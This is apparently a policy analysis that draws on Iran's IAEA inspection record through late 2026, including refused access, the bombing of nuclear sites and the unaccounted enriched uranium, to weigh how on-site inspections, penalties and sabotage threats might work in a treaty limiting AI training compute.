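The threat of referral to the Security Council seems to have achieved more than the referral itself. In October 2003, days before a deadline set by the board, Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges at Kalaye Electric. In 2020 it agreed to open Marivan and Varamin less than three months after the agency complained to the board. After the board referred Iran in 2006, inspectors had less access than before. Iran had other reasons for each decision, so these cases do not prove much, but North Korea also reduced its cooperation after its case reached the Security Council.

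On 12 June 2025, more than six years after inspectors took samples at Turquzabad, the board found Iran in non-compliance because it had not explained the uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day. The board needed another resolution to report the non-compliance to the Security Council, and did not pass it until 9 September 2026, 454 days after the finding. The vote was 23 to 3 with eight abstentions, with Russia, China and Niger against, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Under the consensus rule in the draft AI treaty, China alone could have blocked the resolution.

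Russia and China can veto any new sanctions in the Security Council, so Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organization, called the IAEA board's referral of Iran "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). At the Council's 27 October meeting, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, again asked Iran for access, as Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reported.

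A veto does not protect a state from penalties governments have agreed on in advance. The Security Council resolution that endorsed the JCPOA let any participant complain that Iran had seriously failed to keep its commitments. The old UN sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September, although Russia and China dispute their validity. Iran had therefore already suffered the main penalty the council could have imposed by the time of the 2026 referral.

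An AI agreement could use the same mechanism. If a host kept inspectors out past the deadline, a penalty such as a halt to its chip imports could begin automatically and continue until the council agreed to end it. An import halt would do less harm to a country that makes its own chips, so the United States and China would need a different penalty that hurt them both.

### Does a refusal show guilt?

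Iran says it closed its nuclear sites to inspectors because of the American and Israeli attacks. In Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026), foreign ministry spokesman Esmaeil Baghaei also blames the attacks for the alleged non-compliance. They cannot explain the June 2025 finding of non-compliance, which came the day before the first attack and concerned much older questions. But they may well explain much of the refusal since then, because even a government with nothing to hide might not want to tell its attackers what had survived.

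How much a refusal reveals depends on how often innocent hosts refuse. Suppose a whistleblower's tip gives a 25 percent chance that the example site holds undeclared chips, and that a guilty host would refuse entry 90 percent of the time. These figures are invented, as are the two refusal rates for innocent hosts:

If innocent hosts refuse 10 percent of the time: (0.25 × 0.90) ÷ (0.25 × 0.90 + 0.75 × 0.10) = 75 percent

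If innocent hosts refuse 60 percent of the time: (0.25 × 0.90) ÷ (0.25 × 0.90 + 0.75 × 0.60) ≈ 33 percent

The first result may be more accurate for a commercial data center, where an innocent owner has less to protect. The second seems more realistic for a military base, so a refusal there should raise suspicion only a little.

Iran's record also shows that letting inspectors in is weak evidence of innocence. Iran delayed access or sampling at Kalaye Electric, Marivan and Varamin, where inspectors later found uranium particles. It opened Lavisan-Shian within six days, but it had already razed the buildings, and it opened Turquzabad within two months, but trucks had already taken items away. A host that has already removed the evidence has little reason to refuse, so the host at the example site might invite inspectors in as soon as it had finished trucking the evidence away.

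The nuclear system can penalize a state for refusing access without determining what the site contains. According to UNIDIR, the agency treats denied access as an anomaly and gives the state a chance to explain it. Preventing verification itself also counts as non-compliance. Baker and colleagues mention that an AI agreement could either presume that an uncooperative party has broken the underlying rule or define the lack of cooperation as a procedural violation.

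Defining a refusal as a procedural violation is safer than presuming it means hidden development, particularly in a treaty like the draft by Scher and colleagues. That draft already assumes that unauthorized AI development beyond its limits is aimed at superintelligence. If it made both assumptions, a refusal alone would provide grounds for an attack, and a rival looking for a pretext could ask to inspect whichever base the host was least able to open.

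A small fixed penalty for refusing would not deter a host that was close to finishing a valuable training run. The penalty would have to increase with each day of delay, and the host would need another way to address the suspicion, such as letting inspectors recount its declared chips.

### Responses short of a finding of guilt

Baker and colleagues set out five increasingly severe responses to ambiguous evidence. They were not writing specifically about refused inspections, but the responses could apply to the example site as follows:

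1. **Request clarification.** The two sides could do this through a permanent commission of technical experts, as some arms control treaties do.
2. **Investigate more closely.** The inspecting side could direct more satellites, interviews and random checks at the organizations it suspects. A recount of the host's declared chips would be especially useful, because 10,000 missing chips would support the suspicion without anyone entering the base.
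3. **Use more intrusive methods.** Inspectors might examine code that they would not normally see. This requires the host's cooperation, so a host that had refused entry to the base would probably agree only at its declared data centers.
4. **Demand a precautionary pause.** The host would turn off some or all of its AI data centers during the investigation. Inspectors could confirm this at declared sites but not at the example site.
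5. **Impose part of a penalty.** The other parties could apply a reduced penalty, or apply a full one with some probability, so that a host could not build up a serious violation from many ambiguous ones.

A pause would also make refusal expensive. Baker and colleagues use a rental price of $2 an hour for an H100 in one calculation. At that price, turning off 100,000 declared chips would cost the host $4.8 million a day. The loss would matter to a company, but a government might accept it to keep foreigners off a military base.

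Taking these steps one at a time would be too slow for the example site. The draft gives a host five days to clarify a concern, but the site could pass the FLOP ceiling in about three days. The recount and the pause would have to start during the clarification period.

If the host sat on the draft's council, it could also veto any measure that required the council's approval. The other side could appeal to the UN Security Council, but the United States and China have vetoes there as well. The remaining options short of force would mainly be trade restrictions, asset freezes and visa bans, which governments can already impose without an AI treaty.

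## How the attacks of 2025 and 2026 changed access in Iran

Israel and the United States went beyond trade restrictions and asset freezes when they bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and they went to war with Iran again in February 2026. As of early December 2026, Iran had not let inspectors into the bombed sites since the first attack.

### The plant inspectors never saw

On 12 June 2025, the day the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, in central Iran. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing that day and the visit never took place. Diplomats think the plant is in a tunnel network there that was among the targets, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). In a confidential report of 13 November 2026, 17 months after the planned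 visit, the agency said it still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material.

A single visit would have answered both questions as of that date. Iran could have moved equipment afterwards, but the agency could have compared later observations with its first ones, as it did at Kalaye Electric in 2003.

The United States joined the bombing, which lasted 12 days, and Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency. On 9 September 2025, Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on a process for resuming inspections at the bombed sites. Grossi told the board that by 19 November inspectors had returned to many of the facilities that the attacks had not damaged (IAEA (2025)). But Iran had taken no steps to carry out the Cairo agreement. After the board passed a critical resolution that month, Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi declared the agreement terminated, as Arms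 Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reported.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Agence France-Presse, carried by Al-Monitor, reported strikes on nuclear facilities in the new war, but Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reported no major strikes on nuclear sites since the 2025 campaign. Both could be right if the 2026 strikes on nuclear sites were small.

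### What the June 2026 memorandum required

Pakistan helped arrange a ceasefire in April, and the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum of understanding on 17 June. Axios' *READ* (2026) published the memorandum's 14 paragraphs as an American official had read them aloud to reporters. The two sides had 60 days to negotiate a final deal and could extend that period. They would agree on how to deal with Iran's enriched uranium, at a minimum by diluting it on site "under the supervision of the IAEA". No paragraph named a site that inspectors could enter or set a date.

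US Vice President JD Vance said that inspectors would return under the agreement, though he also called it "a very general document" (Guldogan, 2026, *Vance says nuclear inspectors to return to Iran under peace deal*). Grossi argued that his staff could not supervise the work without inspecting. He said of the inspections, "This is going to happen" (ABC News, 2026, *UN nuclear agency boss says inspectors will visit Iran's sites*). Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, replied that there was "no plan for access to the attacked facilities" and that the final agreement would settle the matter (Davenport, 2026, *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*).

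Grossi was right that the dilution of uranium can only be supervised on site. But the memorandum supports Iran's position on timing, because it left both the method and the schedule to later talks. In the meantime, Iran was also to maintain the "current status quo" of its nuclear program, and the bombed sites were closed when the presidents signed. Iran's safeguards agreement required access regardless of the memorandum, but the memorandum gave Iran another reason to postpone it.

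The drafters of an AI agreement could easily make the same mistake. If the United States and China agreed that an international body would "supervise" the shutdown of certain chips, the host country could accept the text and still argue for months about when supervision began. To prevent this, the agreement would need to name the buildings and the date of the first visit.

The ceasefire broke down after about two weeks, when the United States blamed Iran for drone attacks on two ships and retaliated. By November the talks were deadlocked. The agency's only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power reactor. JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) dates that visit to 12–15 September.

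The November board meeting gave inspectors no new access. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said that no technical obstacle kept inspectors out. Iran, China and Russia made full inspections conditional on an end to the attacks and threats, and on credible assurances that neither would recur, according to *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of ‘Unprovoked Aggression’* from Al-Manar, a Lebanese broadcaster linked to Hezbollah. On 29 November Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, added another condition, saying that the agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026).

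### What the bombs destroyed and what outsiders can no longer see

The bombing destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants then known to be operating. Five months later Iran did not appear able to enrich uranium or make centrifuges in significant quantities, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*. Inspectors had spent years counting centrifuges at those plants and could report that Iran was installing more, but they had no power to stop it.

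That assessment relies on satellite images, which cannot show what is inside the Isfahan tunnels. Even so, ABC News reported in June 2026 that both Iran and the IAEA said Iran had not been enriching. The agency was more cautious in its formal position, telling its members that month that it could not say whether Iran had suspended all enrichment-related work, according to All Israel News.

After the bombing, the uranium that Iran had already enriched remained unaccounted for. The agency estimated that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent, a short technical step from the 90 percent typical of weapons. About 42 kg would in theory be enough for one bomb if enriched further, according to The Jerusalem Post, so the stock could have supplied about ten. The agency's estimate for June 2025 is still the latest.

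Under the agency's guidelines, inspectors should normally verify such material every month, according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify*. By the November 2026 report, they had missed 17 monthly checks, and the agency could no longer state the stock's size, composition or location.

In February, the IAEA confirmed that Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent in the Isfahan tunnels and reported regular vehicle traffic at the entrance, according to ThePrint. Grossi said in March that the agency believed a significant amount was there. Araghchi said in June that the material was "under the rubble" and that Iran had no immediate plans to retrieve it, Guldogan reported. These accounts are compatible, but satellite images can't reliably show whether a truck is carrying uranium.

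This loss was worse because the agency had already lost track of how many centrifuges Iran had made after 2021. Until the bombing, it could still verify the highly enriched uranium. Now it can account for neither, so it cannot rule out that Iran has hidden centrifuges and the uranium to feed them.

Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, blamed the attacks for ending the monitoring (*Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors*, 2025). The Jewish Press editorial *Debunking Iran's Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026) replied that nothing in the Non-Proliferation Treaty suspends inspections until the agency issues a political statement. Iran had admitted inspectors to its declared enrichment plants throughout the earlier disputes, so the attacks are the best explanation for why that access stopped when it did. But Iran could reopen the sites, and it has chosen to keep them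 closed for a year and a half.

The bombing therefore seems to have delayed Iran's production of enriched uranium but left inspectors unsure where the existing stock is. If most of it is still buried at Isfahan, the attackers may have gained several years. If Iran has moved even a tenth of it to a hidden plant, the bombing may have left the more dangerous part of the program intact and unobserved.

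### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

Some strategists want governments to use the threat of force to restrain AI development. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, describes a form of deterrence called "mutual assured AI malfunction". If one state tried to gain a decisive lead through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They might start by secretly tampering with a training run, move on to open cyberattacks on a data center's power or cooling, and finally bomb the building. A government that expected this would have less reason to race for dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the major powers are already roughly in this position, and they want to make it more stable. They recommend building data centers far from cities, so that a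 strike would kill fewer people, and using inspections to reduce the risk that a rival attacks because it has misjudged a project.

A threat of sabotage works only if the rival making it can find the project in time and distinguish it from permitted work. Inspections or spies could provide that information. The host knows that inspections are therefore useful to a government considering a strike.

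Years of American and Israeli threats did not stop Iran from enriching uranium to 60 percent, though they may have discouraged it from building a weapon. Eslami says that Iran built its underground sites because of the threats. That explanation serves Iran's interests, but it is plausible, and the Institute for Science and International Security saw what looked like new barriers against cruise missiles at an Isfahan tunnel entrance in November 2025. A government that expected strikes on its AI projects would also have reason to build smaller halls and put some of them underground, where inspectors would have more trouble finding them.

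### Would a host admit inspectors whose findings could guide a strike?

Iran says it has no guarantee that the United States, which sits on the IAEA's board, would not use inspection findings for further attacks. It also points to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear program. *War of Statements at IAEA Meeting*, published by the partisan Iranian news agency ABNA, adds that inspectors' data could identify new targets. The Jewish Press argues instead that transparency is the surest protection against attack.

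The bombing of Natanz and Fordow makes that reassurance hard to accept, because both were declared plants that inspectors visited regularly. Secrecy also has risks, since a rival that cannot find the uranium may assume it is being made into a weapon. But a government deciding whether to open a building to inspectors would be right to consider that inspections did not protect those two sites.

At the example site, the accusing government would already know where the building is, because it has to name the building to request a visit. Inspectors could still tell it whether the hall contains AI chips, where the power and cooling connections are, and whether the servers are still there. Confirming the chips matters most, because few governments would bomb a military base if they were only 25 percent sure it held AI chips.

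A simple calculation shows how this could affect an innocent host. Suppose it expects a 10 percent chance of a strike if it refuses inspectors, 2 percent if they clear the hall and 40 percent if they wrongly report a violation. These figures are invented. If *p* is the chance of a wrong report, the host is safer admitting inspectors as long as:

2 + 38*p* < 10, which means *p* < 21 percent

Now suppose the rival has a record of bombing inspected sites, so the host thinks that being cleared would reduce the risk only to 9 percent:

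9 + 31*p* < 10, which means *p* < 3 percent

In the second case, even a small doubt about the inspectors is enough for an innocent host to refuse. A guilty host would refuse in both cases, because it would expect inspectors to report its violation. Attacks on inspected sites give more innocent hosts a reason to refuse, so a refusal becomes weaker evidence of a violation.

Iran still let inspectors into many undamaged facilities in late 2025 and has continued to admit them to Bushehr. After an attack, an AI host might similarly close its military data centers but keep admitting inspectors to its commercial ones, which would worry them least.

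### What a strike on a data center would achieve

Chips are easier to move than an enrichment plant, and their product is easier to save.

| | Iran's enrichment program | The example site |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed plant | Large halls, some deep underground | A hall, with a substation and cooling equipment that are hard to bury |
| Machines | Centrifuges that Iran makes itself | 10,000 H100s, which a rehearsed crew could remove in about 18 hours |
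| Product | Uranium, which the host can move but not copy | A model, which the host can copy in minutes |
| What a strike interrupts | Enrichment, until Iran builds another plant | Training, until the host finds another hall with 10 MW |
| What outsiders may lose track of | The uranium | The surviving chips and every copy of the model |

Striking the example site would be easier than striking a plant inside a mountain. Even if the host put the servers underground, it would have to release 10 MW of heat above ground, and wrecking the cooling equipment would stop the servers without hitting them. The host could then repair the cooling or move the chips, but either might take weeks or months without a spare hall.

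The benefit of a strike would depend heavily on timing. A strike on the first day of a training run might destroy most of the host's work. But operators regularly save a run's state so they can resume it after a failure. If the host kept a recent copy elsewhere, a strike would destroy only the work done since then. A forbidden run there might take only about three days, and a strike after it finished would not harm any copy of the model stored elsewhere.

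The host could also replace the chips for a little over $300 million. Export controls might slow the purchase, but a government that had secretly filled the hall once could probably do it again.

Strikes would do more lasting damage to the largest data centers. If Colossus 2's 1.1 million H100-equivalents were all H100s, they would cost about $34 billion at the same price. The rehearsed crew, which needs 15.6 hours to bring the example site's servers to the loading dock, would need about 72 days for 110 times as many. No government could quietly move or replace that many chips. But inspections would also work best at a site that large, because it is easy to find and its chips are easy to count. Bombing would achieve the least against small hidden halls, where inspectors most need help.

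A strike could also make the chip register unreliable. Suppose an attacker bombed a declared data center with 50,000 chips and the host then kept inspectors out. The host could say that the bombs had destroyed every chip, and nobody could check. Anywhere from zero to 50,000 chips might have survived, and 50,000 would fill the example site five times. As with Iran's uranium, the last verified figure would date from before the attack.

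### Separating inspection from targeting

Negotiators could limit what inspectors pass on. A report might say only whether a hall broke the rules, leaving out the layout, the depth of the building and the position of its power and cooling equipment. This would make a precise strike harder to plan, but an attacker would most want to know whether there was a violation, and the report would still reveal that. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would instead give Washington and Beijing all the findings.

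Parties could promise not to attack any site that inspectors are visiting or have cleared. India and Pakistan signed a similar agreement in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they exchange lists of the sites every January. However, the promise not to use force in the June 2026 memorandum lasted about two weeks. Netanyahu said that Israel was not bound by it, so a host would also need promises from its rival's allies. The draft treaty would have to change too, because it allows military attack as a last resort.

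A promise that protected every inspected site would also protect cheats, who could admit inspectors, let them find the forbidden chips and continue training. If the promise ended as soon as inspectors reported a violation, a guilty host would have no reason to let them in. Negotiators could compromise by protecting the site for 30 days after the report, to give the host time to hand over its chips. But in 30 days the example site could perform about 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the ceiling, unless inspectors stayed and made sure the hall was switched off.

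Excluding inspectors who come from any country that has threatened the host would address the host's fear that an inspector is also a spy. But that country would still see the findings if it sat on the council that received them. The United States and China also have many of the people who could recognize a disguised AI server, and each would be reluctant to rely on a team without its own experts.

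With a reliable chip register, inspectors could sometimes avoid entering the sensitive building. If 10,000 registered chips were missing, the host could truck them to a neutral warehouse for inspectors to test and match to the register. That would resolve the suspicion about those chips, but it would not reveal whether the building also held chips that nobody had ever registered. A host in the middle of a valuable training run would also not want to unplug the chips it was asked to move.

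Grossi suggests taking "gradual, technical steps" in Iran to build confidence before full inspections resume. In a country hosting AI data centers, inspectors might first check chip records, then visit an undamaged commercial data center, and finally go to the military base. The host would find each step easier to accept than an immediate search. But it could stop after the easy ones, as Iran has done by opening Bushehr while keeping inspectors away from the places where its highly enriched uranium might be.
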